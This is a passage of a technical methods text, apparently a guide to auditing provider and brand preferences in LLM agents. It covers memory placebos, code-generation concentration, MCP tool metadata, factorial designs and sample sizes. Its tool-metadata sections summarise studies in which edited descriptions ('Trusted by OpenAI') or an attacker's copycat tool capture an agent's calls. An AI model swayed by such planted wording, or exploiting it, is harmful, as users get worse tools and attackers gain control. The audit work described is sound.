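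The experiment also included a placebo, a memory that the user keeps a houseplant on their desk. It had no detectable effect on average, but using it as the baseline instead of no memory changed one conclusion. Compared with no memory, a memory that the user was a Democrat shifted citations to the left by 0.035 on a scale from −1 to 1, which could have been chance. Compared with the houseplant memory, the shift was 0.05 and could be distinguished from zero. Deleting a memory and replacing it with an irrelevant one are both reasonable ways to neutralize it, but they can give different results when effects are small.

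Without any memory, all six models still cited left-leaning publishers more than right-leaning ones among their first three sources. This preference can't simply be attributed to the publishers' names, because the articles also differed in content.

### When nobody supplies any candidates

An experimenter can also remove the candidate names from the context. If a user asks for a speech transcription program but names no service, the model has to supply a name itself instead of choosing from names it was given. If the system prompt is neutral and the model has no memory or search, its choice must come from the weights.

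Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, ran such a test with seven models. They asked for Python code in 30 kinds of application, repeated each request 20 times and identified the provider of each service in the code. To measure how concentrated the choices were, they used the Gini index. If $n$ providers were used $x_1, \dots, x_n$ times, in order from least to most, and $N$ times in total, the index is

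$$G = \frac{2}{nN}\left(x_1 + 2x_2 + \dots + n x_n\right) - \frac{n+1}{n}$$

The index is 0 when every provider gets the same number of uses. For five providers with 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6 uses, it is 1.6 − 1.2, or 0.4. The median in the study was 0.80. The most extreme case was DeepSeek-V2.5 on speech recognition, where 98.6% of its programs used Google's services and the index was 0.94.

The index has no natural baseline when the model can name any provider. Its maximum is $1 - 1/n$, where $n$ counts every provider that any of the seven models used for that application. If one model uses an obscure provider once, the index rises for the other six. Equal use of every existing provider wouldn't be a sensible goal anyway.

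Zhang and colleagues also compared the results with market shares. Amazon had 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft 23%, but in the models' code for cloud hosting, Amazon's share was above 30% and Microsoft's was only 2%. So popularity among customers doesn't fully explain the models' choices. The gap may still arise because programmers publish far more example code for Amazon's services than for Microsoft's, but the researchers couldn't check this because they had no access to the training data.

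The test also can't distinguish favoring a provider from knowing how to use it. A model that has seen thousands of programs that use Google's speech service will probably write better code for it than for a rival's, and the user may welcome that. The provider a model names first can also differ from the one it would choose from a list, just as many models name Nike but recommend Brooks.

Other results from the same study support this distinction. When the user's code already contained a service, the models replaced it with another provider's in only 2% of 571,057 responses. The providers they switched to didn't match the ones they favored when they wrote code from scratch. An auditor who wants to know whether an agent will override a user's choice should therefore test for that directly.

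Instructions to be fair and objective did not significantly reduce the concentration here either. Asking for several versions of the program with different services lowered the index by 0.10 on average, but the user then has to choose among five programs.

Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash preferred Google in 8 of the 15 applications for which Google, Amazon and Microsoft all offer a service, while most of the other models favored Amazon. Models may therefore favor their makers. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) examines this possibility with VIBENCH, a benchmark that covers code generation and agents that choose tools and services.

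An agent that is given no candidate products sometimes builds its own solution instead of choosing one. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 open-ended requests in real software projects, without naming any tools. The agent wrote its own solution at least some of the time in 12 of 20 categories, and this was the most common single answer overall. A measure that counted only named companies would leave out these cases and overstate how often the agent chose each company. An existing project also provides context that can affect the choice. If a project already runs on Amazon's servers, choosing another Amazon service may just be practical, so an auditor would have to repeat the request in an empty project before attributing the choice to the weights.

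## Stripping tool metadata

An agent choosing among tools can't inspect the programs themselves, so it relies on the tool metadata, which each provider writes and can change at any time. Because providers describe their tools differently, a preference for one provider's tool is hard to interpret. It is fairly easy to test, though, because an experimenter can rewrite the metadata without changing the software.

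### What the model sees of a tool

Under MCP, a provider offers its tools through a server. The user's application gets a list of tools from each connected server and passes the combined list to the model. Li and colleagues divide what the model receives into four parts. The table shows the two versions of each part that they used for an email-sending tool.

| Part | Common or fuller version | Rarer or shorter version |
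|---|---|---|
| Server name | `email-server` | `message-server` |
| Tool name | `send_email` | `send_gmail` |
| Description | Explains the fields and the reply | "Send a new email." |
| Parameter schema | `to`, `subject`, `body` | `recipient_id`, `subject`, `message` |

The model doesn't have access to the tools' code, so it can't determine which tool is faster or more accurate, or whether two tools run the same program. It also can't verify who operates a server.

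A provider's name can appear in any of the four parts, but it is most likely to appear in the server name. Two servers may both offer a tool called `search`, so the Model Context Protocol specification advises applications to tell them apart, for example by putting a server identifier before the tool's name. The schema can also contain its own text, such as the note "City name or zip code" on the `location` field of an example weather tool in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026).

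The specification also allows a display title, icons and notes on the tool's behavior. Applications may differ in how much of this they pass on, so an auditor should record the exact text that reaches the model. Servers should return their tools in the same order every time to make caching easier, but this gives the same tool the best position in every run unless the auditor shuffles the list.

### How wording wins calls

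A provider can gain calls by editing its tool's description, without improving the tool. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, took 258 requests from a benchmark, each with one tool that could answer it. They added a copy of the tool with an edited description and showed each pair in both orders. The table gives the share of cases in which the model called each version correctly. A model could call both versions, so the two shares can add up to more than 100%.

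| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1: edited, original | Qwen2.5-7B: edited, original |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the tool the most effective one and says to use it whenever possible | 78.3%, 10.5% | 66.9%, 8.5% |
| "This function is actively maintained." | 79.7%, 18.6% | 47.7%, 27.1% |
| "Developed by Google." | 66.7%, 46.5% | 37.4%, 37.6% |
| Six edits combined | 75.6%, 6.2% | 69.6%, 6.2% |

The third edit is close to the test an auditor needs, but the rival tool's metadata named no developer. GPT-4.1 used the edited copy 29% to 44% more often than the original, whichever of six technology companies the added sentence named. The sentence may have worked mainly because it mentioned a well-known company. To find a preference for Google specifically, the experimenter would have to name another company as the rival's developer.

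When "Trusted by OpenAI" was added to the end of a copied tool's description, OpenAI's o4-mini used the copy in 76.0% of cases and the original in 8.8%. This result has the same problem, because the ten-model comparison that produced it included no other company's name. It therefore doesn't show that o4-mini favors its maker.

Faghih and colleagues conclude that Qwen2.5-7B resists name-dropping, but their own control test suggests that the order of the tools could explain the result. When both tools had the same description, the model called the first one correctly in 76.7% of cases and the second in none. If a model always chose the first tool, each copy would average about 38% across both orders, almost exactly the result with "Developed by Google". The model may have a preference for Google that is too weak to overcome the order of the list.

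### Scrambling and swapping the metadata

Blankenstein and colleagues damaged parts of the metadata, or moved them between tools, to find out which parts cause a preference. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) and GPT-3.5 (2023), so the effect sizes may not hold for current models. The shift in the table is the total variation distance between the tools' shares before and after a change.

| Change | Shift for Gemini 2.5 Flash |
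|---|---|
| Scramble all names, descriptions and parameter descriptions | Largest |
| Scramble descriptions and parameter descriptions, keep names | 0.450 |
| Scramble only the most chosen tool's description | 0.419 |
| Swap the descriptions of the most and least chosen tools | 0.338 |
| Scramble all names, shuffle them among the tools, or scramble only the most chosen tool's name | Smaller and less consistent |
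| Scramble only the parameter descriptions | Smallest |

GPT-3.5 also responded more to tool descriptions than to names or parameter descriptions. Its choices shifted less than Gemini's, by an average of 0.234 across the changes compared with 0.310.

Swapping the descriptions of the most and least chosen tools had very different effects in different groups of tools. In one group, it reversed which of the two was chosen more often. In another, the least chosen tool gained only a little, while the shares of tools the researchers hadn't changed also shifted. In a third, the swap had almost no effect. A good description clearly makes a tool much more likely to be chosen in some groups, but an auditor can't assume that it explains a preference in the group under study.

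Shuffling the names works like the name swaps described earlier, so it comes closest to testing loyalty to a provider. But a shift doesn't show where the choices went. A small shift could mean that a few choices followed the names, or that some changed because the names no longer matched the descriptions. An auditor who repeats this test should count how often the model chooses each name as well as each tool.

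### What remains after a full scramble

Scrambling all the metadata made Gemini's choices less even. Their average distance from an equal split was 0.365 with the original metadata and about 0.42 to 0.43 after either the full scramble or a scramble of only the descriptions and parameter descriptions. Chance alone would produce about 0.04, as calculated earlier.

This remaining bias can't be loyalty to a provider's name, because the names were random strings too. However, the scramble replaced the parameters' descriptions but kept their names, types and grouping. Suppose a user asks for the weather in Paris and every description is gibberish. A tool with a field called `city` still looks suitable, while a tool with a field called `q` might do anything. A sensible agent would choose the first tool nearly every time, so its choices would be more concentrated than when all five descriptions mentioned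 the weather.

Blankenstein and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and there are others. A model might recognize a provider from an unusual field name and so keep some of its preference for that provider after the scramble. Deciding between these explanations requires experiments that change the schema itself.

### Changing one field at a time

Li and colleagues ran such experiments in August and September 2026 and published them in October. They started from the metadata of 367,174 MCP tools and found that tools that do the same job often have very different schemas. The 169 tools named `send_email` used 78 different sets of parameters.

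The experiments covered five tasks: sending email, getting the weather, placing an order, and creating an issue or a pull request on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The five models were GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. Apart from the part under test, the tools in each comparison differed only in two random letters used to tell them apart. The estimates come from the conditional logit model described earlier.

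The table summarizes the results with three candidate tools. The last column converts the median size of the reliable effects into odds.

| Part changed | Estimates reliably different from zero | Direction | Typical effect on odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server name | 19 of 29 | 17 favor the common form | 4.4 times |
| Tool name | 6 of 29 | All favor the common form | 2.3 times |
| Description | 21 of 30 | All favor the fuller text | 5.6 times |
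| Parameter schema | 23 of 28 | 22 favor the common form | 46 times |

In two further schema comparisons, the model chose the common form every time, so the effect was too strong to estimate. When two email tools differed in all four parts at once, schemas also had the largest effect in four of the five models.

These figures depend on which versions the researchers compared. Renaming the field `to` as `recipient_id` cut a tool's selection rate to between 1% and 10%, depending on the model. Renaming it `receiver` left the rate between 35% and 51%, where 50% would mean no preference. The word "receiver" never appeared in the requests, so the models weren't just matching words. Li and colleagues suggest that `recipient_id` sounds like a field for an account number, but the user had supplied an email address.

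A follow-up test supports this. When both tools carried the same explanations of their fields, the tool with `to` won only 50–60% of the time, down from 90–99%. Scrambling parameter descriptions may have done so little in the earlier study because it left the field names in place and affected all the tools equally.

Some of the schema preferences are reasonable. For creating a GitHub issue, one tool listed four fields (owner, repository, title and text), while the other accepted a single container with no description of its contents. A careful programmer would also choose the first tool. In other cases the preference harmed the user. When a user asked to copy someone in on an email and the only tool that could do this used `recipient_id`, three of the models chose it in 53–67% of trials and picked the other tool in the rest.

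The effect of a tool's description depended on the other tools' descriptions. In the email task, Gemini strongly preferred the tool with a fuller description when only one of the three had one, but preferred the tool with the short description when the other two had fuller ones. A provider's advantage can therefore change when a competitor joins the list, even if the provider's own metadata stays the same.

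### Equal metadata, then one name

Since wording and schemas can matter this much, an auditor who wants to measure the effect of a provider's name should first make everything else equal. The model can't see the code, so every candidate can even run the same program. The test then has five steps:

1. Connect all the candidates to one program, so that they return the same results and the same errors.
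2. Give them the same description and the same schema, including explanations of the fields. Remove the provider's name from titles, notes and results.
3. Label each candidate with a random string, and draw new strings for every run in case the model likes one of them.
4. Rotate the order and check that each candidate gets an equal share of the choices. Record how often the model takes the first tool.
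5. Add one provider's name to each server name and change nothing else. Rotate the names through the positions and calculate the selection rate of each name.

In step 4 the candidates differ only in meaningless labels, so an uneven result points to a fault in the set-up. Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, show why this check is useful. They tested whether an attacker's tool could take calls from a legitimate one. In one condition, the attacker's tool copied the legitimate tool's name and description and accepted the same inputs. GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 chose the attacker's tool in all 50 runs. With so little to tell the tools apart, an impartial agent would have chosen each about half the time. The paper doesn't report balancing the tools' order, so the attacker's tool may have been in the position these models favor.

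Claude Sonnet 5 asked the user for clarification in 94% of the runs in that condition. An auditor should count these responses separately, because asking which tool to use doesn't show a preference for either.

Equal shares in step 4 don't show that the test can detect a preference, because position may be hiding it, as described earlier. Suppose that an agent takes the first of $K$ tools in a share $p$ of its runs and chooses freely in the rest, where it picks a certain provider at a rate $q$. Then the provider's selection rate $S$ exceeds an equal share by

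$$S - \frac{1}{K} = (1-p)\left(q - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

If there are five tools, $p$ is 0.9 and the agent picks Google whenever position doesn't determine its choice, Google gets 28% of the choices, only 8 points above an equal share. When $p$ is 1, the test can't detect a preference between names. The auditor could then let the model reason for longer, which reduced some position effects in shopping experiments.

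Li and colleagues ran a comparison that resembles step 5. They used three tools for creating GitHub issues that differed only in whether their server was called `github-server` or `pygithub-server`. When only one tool's server was called `github-server`, GPT-5.4 mini chose that tool in 95% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash chose it in 3%. A model's choice can therefore depend almost entirely on the server name, and two models can have opposite preferences. But a model may favor `github-server` either because it sounds official or because it matches the word "GitHub" in the request.

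Provider names often describe what the provider sells, so it is often unclear whether a model chooses a provider because of the words in its name or because of what it learned about the company in training. For example, a model may choose a company called WeatherAPI for weather requests because of the word "weather". To test this, the auditor can add a made-up company with the same word in its name, such as "WeatherLine". If the model chooses both equally often, the preference probably comes from the word rather than the company.

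### When the tools do different things

Real tools rarely do exactly the same job. One weather service may forecast three days and another fourteen, or only one email tool may let the agent copy people in. A shared schema can include only the fields that all the tools support, so the test removes any advantage a tool gets from its other fields. If an agent uses the fourteen-day service for every request, including requests for tomorrow's weather, the test can show whether it responds to the provider's name, but not whether it is right to prefer that service for a trip next week.

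Restoring the name may also bring back assumptions about these differences. A model may choose Google's translation tool because it expects the tool to support more languages, even though the shared description doesn't list any. Listing the same supported languages for every candidate should reduce this effect, much as adding the same price to two listings reduced the preference for certain shops.

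The schema can affect how well an agent performs. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) tested eleven models on tool schemas rewritten in up to 32 ways that allowed the same actions. Success rates ranged from 0% to 97% depending on the schema alone. Training a model on a rewritten schema helped only with that schema. An agent may therefore favor a provider because it has learned to use that provider's usual fields correctly, which benefits the user. Giving every tool the same schema hides this benefit, and a badly chosen schema could make all the tools hard to use.

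To test how much a provider's name matters when the tools differ, the auditor can keep the tools' real schemas and descriptions, remove the providers' names from them, and swap only the server names. If the agent favors a name when the metadata is equal but the name makes no difference on the real tools, differences in function or wording probably outweigh it in practice. As in any name swap, the auditor should avoid implausible combinations of name and tool.

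## Combining the removals in one experiment

The tests so far mostly change one kind of input at a time. But an agent reads all its inputs together, and one input can make another more or less persuasive. So how much of a preference an input seems to explain can depend on which other inputs the experimenter has already removed.

### When two inputs interact

In this invented example, an agent chooses between two headphone listings, one of them Brand A's. The experimenter measures Brand A's selection rate under four conditions, or cells, and balances the order of the listings in each.

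| | Names visible | Names masked |
|---|---|---|
| Original content | 80% | 60% |
| Neutral content | 62% | 50% |

Removing both inputs lowers the rate at which the agent chooses Brand A from 80% to 50%, a drop of 30 points. If the experimenter neutralizes the content first, the rate falls by 18 points, and masking the names then lowers it by another 12. If the experimenter masks the names first, with the same agent and data, the rate falls by 20 points, and neutralizing the content then lowers it by only 10.

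The credit changes because the inputs interact. Showing the names adds 20 points with the original content but only 12 with neutral content. The interaction is the difference between these two effects:

$$(80 - 60) - (62 - 50) = 8$$

The content alone adds 10 points, the name alone adds 12, and having both adds another 8. Perhaps the agent gives more weight to a claim in the original description when it comes from a familiar brand. The drop from removing the first input, whichever it is, includes all 8 of those extra points.

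One common remedy is to average each input's contribution over every possible order of removal. The result is the Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, who devised it to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here it gives

$$\text{content} = \frac{18 + 10}{2} = 14, \qquad \text{name} = \frac{20 + 12}{2} = 16$$

The shares add up to 30, but they split the 8 points evenly, and nothing in the agent's behavior supports assigning half of them to the name. The shares also don't predict the effect of a repair. A shop that cleans up its content and leaves the names visible will lower Brand A's rate by 18 points, although the content's share is 14.

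When causes interact, no single number gives the share of the preference that comes from the weights, but an auditor can still determine whether the choice follows the name under stated conditions. With neutral content, Brand A's name raises its rate from 50% to 62%. The auditor can check this by swapping the names, because Brand A should get about 62% whichever listing carries its name. With the original content, the name adds 20 points. An auditor should report both figures and the conditions for each.

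The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. Suppose two inputs each raise a rate from 50% to 80% on their own. Adding the two increases predicts a rate of 110%, which is impossible. On the odds scale, each input multiplies the odds by 4, so the two together predict odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. An auditor who finds 94% will report an interaction of −16 points on the percentage scale and none on the odds scale. The headphone example has an interaction on both scales, since multiplying the odds predicts 71% for the top left cell, well below the actual 80%.

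### Removing one input at a time

The simplest plan is to remove one input at a time from the full context, measure the change, and restore the input before removing the next. With four inputs, this takes five cells, including the unchanged one. In the example, the measured effect is 20 points for the name and 18 for the content. These add up to 38 because both figures include the 8-point interaction, so the sum counts it twice.

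Removing one input at a time can also miss both causes. Suppose Brand A has a famous name and the best rating, and either is enough to make the agent choose it every time. Removing just one of them doesn't change the choice because the other is still enough, so the measured effect of each is zero.

Something close to this happens when one attribute dominates. In a small experiment with three products instead of two, Cherep and colleagues found that being the highest rated raised a product's chance of selection by 98.0 points with o3. A persuasive line added 4.9 points, which can't be distinguished from zero. Because the ratings decided almost every choice, we can infer almost nothing from this result about how o3 would treat the line if the ratings were equal.

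Testing one factor at a time is still useful for screening a long list of possible causes. *What Gets Cited* (2026) tested 18 factors that might affect which of two sources an AI answer engine cites first. Each of the 17 content factors had 2,400 trials, split between the two orders of the sources, and the test of position had 1,200, for a total of 42,000. Testing every combination of 18 factors with two settings each would require 262,144 conditions. But separate tests can't show whether one factor matters more when another is present.

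### Removing inputs in sequence

The experimenter can instead remove the inputs one at a time, without restoring any, until little remains. This also takes five cells for four inputs. The result describes only one of the 24 possible removal orders, though it looks complete because the contributions always add up to the total.

The page-ranking experiment by Monaco and colleagues contains a short sequence of this kind. A page ranked 0.44 positions higher, on a scale of one to five, under its real brand and product names than under invented ones. Replacing only the product name lowered the page by 0.14 positions, and replacing the brand name as well lowered it by another 0.30. No page combined an invented brand name with the real product name, so the split might be different if the brand name were replaced first.

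Song and colleagues restored web addresses and then source names, so they also never tested the names with the addresses still hidden. Adding this fourth condition would let them calculate the interaction between names and addresses.

Four inputs can be removed in 24 different orders, but testing every order takes only 16 cells, one for each combination of kept and removed inputs, because the orders share combinations. Those 16 cells form a full factorial design.

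### Crossing the inputs

A factorial design runs every combination of the inputs' settings. If the name, content, memory and instructions each have two settings, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. Comparing them can show six interactions between two inputs, four among three inputs and one among all four.

An experiment with more cells doesn't necessarily need more runs. If each of the 16 cells has 100 runs, the experimenter can estimate the name's average effect by comparing the 800 runs with visible names to the 800 with masked names. The same 1,600 runs can be used to estimate the average effects of the content, the memory and the instructions. In the other plans, each comparison uses only two cells, so each cell would need 800 runs to match this precision.

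| Plan for four inputs | Cells | Runs for 800-against-800 comparisons | Interactions it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 5 | 4,000 | None |
| In sequence | 5 | 4,000 | None separately |
| Full factorial | 16 | 1,600 | All 11 |
| Half of the factorial | 8 | 1,600 | Two-input interactions, but only in mixed pairs |

Medical researchers use these designs for the same reason. In the trial protocol *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST) to optimize an HIV care continuum*, 512 participants are enough to test five parts of a care program together, whereas five separate experiments would need 2,560.

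The saving applies only to main effects, which are averages over all settings of the other inputs. A simple effect is the effect of one input with the others held at a stated setting, such as the effect of the name in the exact context that users have. In the 16-cell design, that comparison has only 100 runs on each side. *Design of experiments with multiple independent variables* (2009) lists the choice between main and simple effects among the things to consider before picking a design. Studies designed to detect interactions often need four times as many participants as a comparable two-group trial, according to *Urgently seeking efficiency and sustainability of clinical trials in global health*.

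A main effect is a fair summary only if the interactions are small. Monaco and colleagues could check this because they crossed five versions of the names on a page with four versions of its text. With ten page orders, two repetitions, 24 questions and four models, this gave 38,400 rankings. Rewriting the text moved the page by between −0.001 and +0.043 positions, depending on the names, and these differences were not significant. It is therefore reasonable to average the effect over the five sets of names.

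An average would be badly misleading in Chu and Hou's head-to-head tests. The real brand nearly always won unless only its rival's product was good, and then it nearly always lost. Its average win rate over the four combinations is 73%, which is far from its rate in any of them. The interaction between brand and quality accounted for 28% of the variance.

With many inputs, an experimenter can draw combinations at random instead of running them all. Allouah and colleagues did this with position, badges, prices, ratings and review counts. Their formula has a term for each attribute but none for combinations, so they assume that an "Overall Pick" badge multiplies a product's odds by the same amount at every price. A researcher can test this assumption with random combinations, but only by adding the missing terms to the formula.

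### Running half of the cells

If 16 cells are too many, a half-fraction uses eight. We can extend the invented example to show what this loses. The earlier rates still hold when the memory is empty and the instructions are neutral. The original memory praises Brand A. This praise adds 6 points when the names are visible and nothing when they are masked, because the agent then can't tell which listing the praise is about. The instructions have no effect.

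The eight cells are those in which an even number of inputs keep their original form.

| Cell | Name | Content | Memory | Instructions | Brand A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Visible | Original | Original | Original | 86% |
| 2 | Visible | Original | Empty | Neutral | 80% |
| 3 | Visible | Neutral | Original | Neutral | 68% |
| 4 | Visible | Neutral | Empty | Original | 62% |
| 5 | Masked | Original | Original | Neutral | 60% |
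| 6 | Masked | Original | Empty | Original | 60% |
| 7 | Masked | Neutral | Original | Original | 50% |
| 8 | Masked | Neutral | Empty | Neutral | 50% |

Each input appears in its original form in four cells and in its changed form in the other four. Brand A averages 74% when names are visible and 55% when they are masked, so the name's main effect is 19 percentage points. The same calculation correctly gives 14 points for the content, 3 for the memory and 0 for the instructions.

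The interactions are less clear. The experimenter measures the interaction between name and content by comparing the cells where both are original or both are changed (1, 2, 7 and 8) with the rest. The averages are 66.5% and 62.5%, a gap of 4 points. This is half of the earlier 8 because the name's effect is 4 points above its average with the original content and 4 below it with neutral content. But cells 1, 2, 7 and 8 also have memory and instructions both original or both changed, so the gap could equally come from an interaction between those two, for example if the instructions tell the agent to follow the user's saved preferences.

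Both explanations fit all eight cells exactly, but they predict different results for cells that the experimenter didn't run. If names were visible and everything else were neutral, Brand A would get 62% under the name-and-content explanation but 66% under the memory-and-instructions explanation.

The engineering statistics handbook of NIST, the U.S. standards institute, sets out the full pattern for this design. In our example, it mixes up these effects:

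- name × content with memory × instructions
- name × memory with content × instructions
- name × instructions with content × memory
- each main effect with the interaction among the other three inputs.

Relabeling the inputs doesn't help, because the design always mixes the interaction between any two inputs with the interaction between the other two. Estimates of main effects are usually safer, because they are mixed with interactions among three inputs, which tend to be small, though this isn't guaranteed for a language model.

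The experimenter can resolve most of this problem by running the four masked-name cells again with the names visible. The design then has 12 cells, and no interaction between the name and another input is mixed up with any other two-input interaction. This design suits an audit because it includes every combination of the other inputs with the names visible, as users see them. However, the estimates overlap, so they are only about as precise as NIST would expect from eight cells.

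Running only a fraction of the cells saves more as the number of inputs grows. Eight inputs make 256 cells, but 64 are enough to estimate all eight main effects and all 28 two-input interactions if interactions among three or more inputs are negligible. A design that drops a quarter of those 64 cells can estimate the same effects with 48.

### The working order of an audit

An auditor can first remove inputs in sequence, ending with a name swap, to find out whether the preference comes from the inputs or the weights. The auditor can then use a factorial design to cross the inputs that turn out to matter.

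| Step | What to do | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reproduce the preference | Run the original task again, unchanged | Exact model version, date, settings, full context, every choice |
| 2. Freeze the task | Save the request, search results and tool responses, and replay them | The saved text, a digital fingerprint of it, temperature, reasoning effort |
| 3. Balance the order | Rotate or shuffle the candidates | Every candidate's position and label, share of runs that take the first one |
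| 4. Equalize the metadata | Give competing tools the same description and schema | The exact text sent to the model, tool errors, requests for clarification |
| 5. Equalize the content | Match the facts and wording, empty the memory, use neutral instructions | Every edit, any remaining mention of the party |
| 6. Swap the names | Show each name on each listing in each position | Selection rate by name, by listing and by position |
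| 7. Restore the inputs | Put the original inputs back one at a time, with the names visible | Change caused by each input, rate with all of them restored, model version again |

The first step needs new runs because people investigate cases that look suspicious, and some look that way by chance. The original 80% will therefore often shrink when someone repeats the test. If the preference disappears, the auditor should check whether the model or the user's memory has changed before concluding that the original result was due to chance.

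Content comes before names in the order of removal because one persuasive description can hide a strong preference for a name. Chu and Hou showed this with lists of one famous skincare brand and nine invented ones. The famous brand kept a neutral description, while some of the invented brands had descriptions with authoritative claims, such as a fabricated clinical trial.

| Invented brands with such claims | Famous brand's selection rate |
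|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 19.8% |
| 3 | 55.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% |
| 9 | 93.8% |

An auditor who overlooked a single claim of this kind would see the agent usually pass over the famous brand. When all nine rivals made the claims, the claims no longer distinguished one rival from another, and the models mostly chose the famous brand again.

If the audit includes cells with masked names, the auditor should also ask the models to guess the hidden names. When Monaco and colleagues did this with their product pages, the models named the right brand 38% of the time. The rate ranged from 0% for some pages to 100% for two pages from The Ordinary, a skincare brand. Gemini named the right brand 65% of the time and DeepSeek 14%. These figures probably overstate how often models recognize a masked brand in ordinary use, because the question invites a guess. Recognition was unrelated to how much a page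 gained from its real brand.

The last step shows whether the auditor has found all the relevant inputs. In the four-input example, the neutral context with visible names gives Brand A 62%. Restoring the content adds 18 points, restoring the memory adds 6, and restoring the instructions adds nothing, which accounts for the original 86%. If the separate effects don't add up to the total, the restored inputs interact, and a factorial design can show which ones. If the rate stays below 86% with everything restored, the auditor has changed something that isn't on the list, or the model has changed. The names need to be visible in this step because restoring the memory with the names masked would leave Brand A at 50% and make the memory appear to have no effect.

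### When the model changes during the test

Model versions need particular care because a provider can replace a model without telling anyone. Blankenstein and colleagues had to rerun their DeepSeek tests for this reason. They had called the model through `deepseek-chat`, a general address that always leads to the newest version, and one of their later runs took place after an update, so it tested a different model.

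They noticed the problem only because they had repeated the experiment. If they had run the original tool descriptions once before the update and the scrambled ones once after it, the difference between the two models would have looked like an effect of the descriptions.

To avoid this, an auditor should request a dated version of the model where the provider offers one, and save the version name returned with each response. It also helps to run the cells in a mixed order instead of finishing one before starting the next, so that an update affects all the cells about equally and is less likely to look like the effect of an input. The auditor can also repeat the unchanged task at the start, middle and end of the audit to check that its selection rate stays about the same.

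With an open-weight model, the auditor can keep a copy of the weights, so no provider can replace them. Song and colleagues used open-weight models, fixed the temperature and random seed, and checked that repeating a prompt gave the same response. A provider's dated version of a model is less certain to behave the same way over time, because the company can still change the software around the model, including instructions that the auditor never sees.

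## How small or rare a preference each design can detect

In the last example, Brand A's name raised its selection rate from 50% to 62% once all the other inputs were neutral. In 50 runs, that would mean 31 purchases of Brand A. An agent with no preference between two brands will buy a given one at least 31 times in about 6% of such experiments, so 50 runs are too few to tell whether the name matters. The number of runs needed depends mostly on how large the preference is and how often it appears.

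### Choices needed for a given preference

The auditor first picks two error rates. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of flagging an agent that has no preference. The power, usually 80%, is the chance of flagging an agent that has one. If the agent's true selection rate for Brand A is $p$ and an impartial agent's is 50%, the auditor needs this many independent choices:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

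The observed rate varies around the true rate with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For an impartial agent this is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, and a test at the 5% level flags any rate more than 1.96 of these standard deviations from 50%. For the observed rate to pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true rate must be another 0.842 standard deviations beyond it. Solving for $n$ gives the formula.

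| True selection rate | Independent choices needed |
|---|---|
| 62% | 134 |
| 55% | 783 |
| 52% | About 4,900 |

Halving a preference's distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number of choices needed to detect it. In the name swap by Song and colleagues, Llama-4-Scout chose the hotel with the preferred address in 51.2% of 244 choices. If those choices were independent, the test could reliably detect only rates of about 59% or more. Detecting a rate of 51.2% would take well over 10,000 choices.

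An auditor can often detect a preference with fewer cases by comparing the agent's choices on two versions of each case. Suppose an agent sees 1,000 product lists twice, and one listing in each carries Brand A's name the first time and Brand B's the second. The agent picks that listing 54% of the time under Brand A's name and 50% under Brand B's. In two unrelated samples, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. But suppose the agent's choice changed in only 100 of the lists, 70 times in Brand A's favor and 30 times in Brand B's. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would arise less than once in 10,000 times. McNemar's test ignores the cases in which the choice stayed the same and checks whether the changes go both ways equally often.

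*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to seven models that screened job applicants, loan requests and university applications. It used up to 2,500 pairs, and the two versions in each pair differed in one attribute, such as the applicant's gender or religion. The table gives the smallest effect, in percentage points, that the test detects with 80% power if the decision changes in a fifth of the pairs.

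| Pairs | 5% significance level | 0.1% significance level |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.9 | 13.1 |
| 400 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| 800 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| 1,600 | 3.1 | 4.6 |

The test can detect smaller effects when fewer decisions change. Arcuschin and colleagues found 52 biases of 1.5 to 6.0 points. They describe these sizes as lower bounds because their strict thresholds suppress borderline results. But an effect that barely passes a strict threshold is more likely to be an overestimate, because chance variation often helped push the estimate above the threshold.

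If an auditor checks the results after every batch and stops as soon as they look significant, each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Arcuschin and colleagues also checked their results in stages, but they required very strong evidence early on and relaxed the threshold as data accumulated. They also dropped any attribute that had little chance of reaching significance. This reduced the number of model calls by about a third without raising the risk of false alarms.

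### Many runs of one prompt

The formula assumes independent choices, but repeated runs of one prompt usually give similar answers. In an extreme example from *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), a model asked to choose a random popular butterfly answered "Monarch" in all 30 runs. Those answers are evidence about only one prompt, so the researchers also asked the question in other contexts, such as which butterfly should go on a birthday invitation. They call a bias deep if the answer stays the same across these contexts and shallow if it doesn't.

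If each prompt has $m$ runs and any two runs of the same prompt have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of choices needed grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

A correlation of about 0.5 would arise if the agent bought Brand A in 85% of runs with half of the prompts and in 15% with the other half. With ten runs per prompt, the factor is 5.5, so the 783 choices needed to detect a 55% rate become about 4,300, or 431 prompts with ten runs each. Running 783 different prompts once each would be just as precise and take less than a fifth as many runs. With this correlation, the auditor needs at least 392 prompts, however often each one runs.

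A new request or a new pair of listings therefore usually adds more information than another run of an old one. For the same reason, Song and colleagues checked their ratings by resampling whole requests rather than single comparisons. The more than 100,000 shopping comparisons for GPT-5.6-Luna came from at most 1,500 requests.

### Preferences that appear in few tasks

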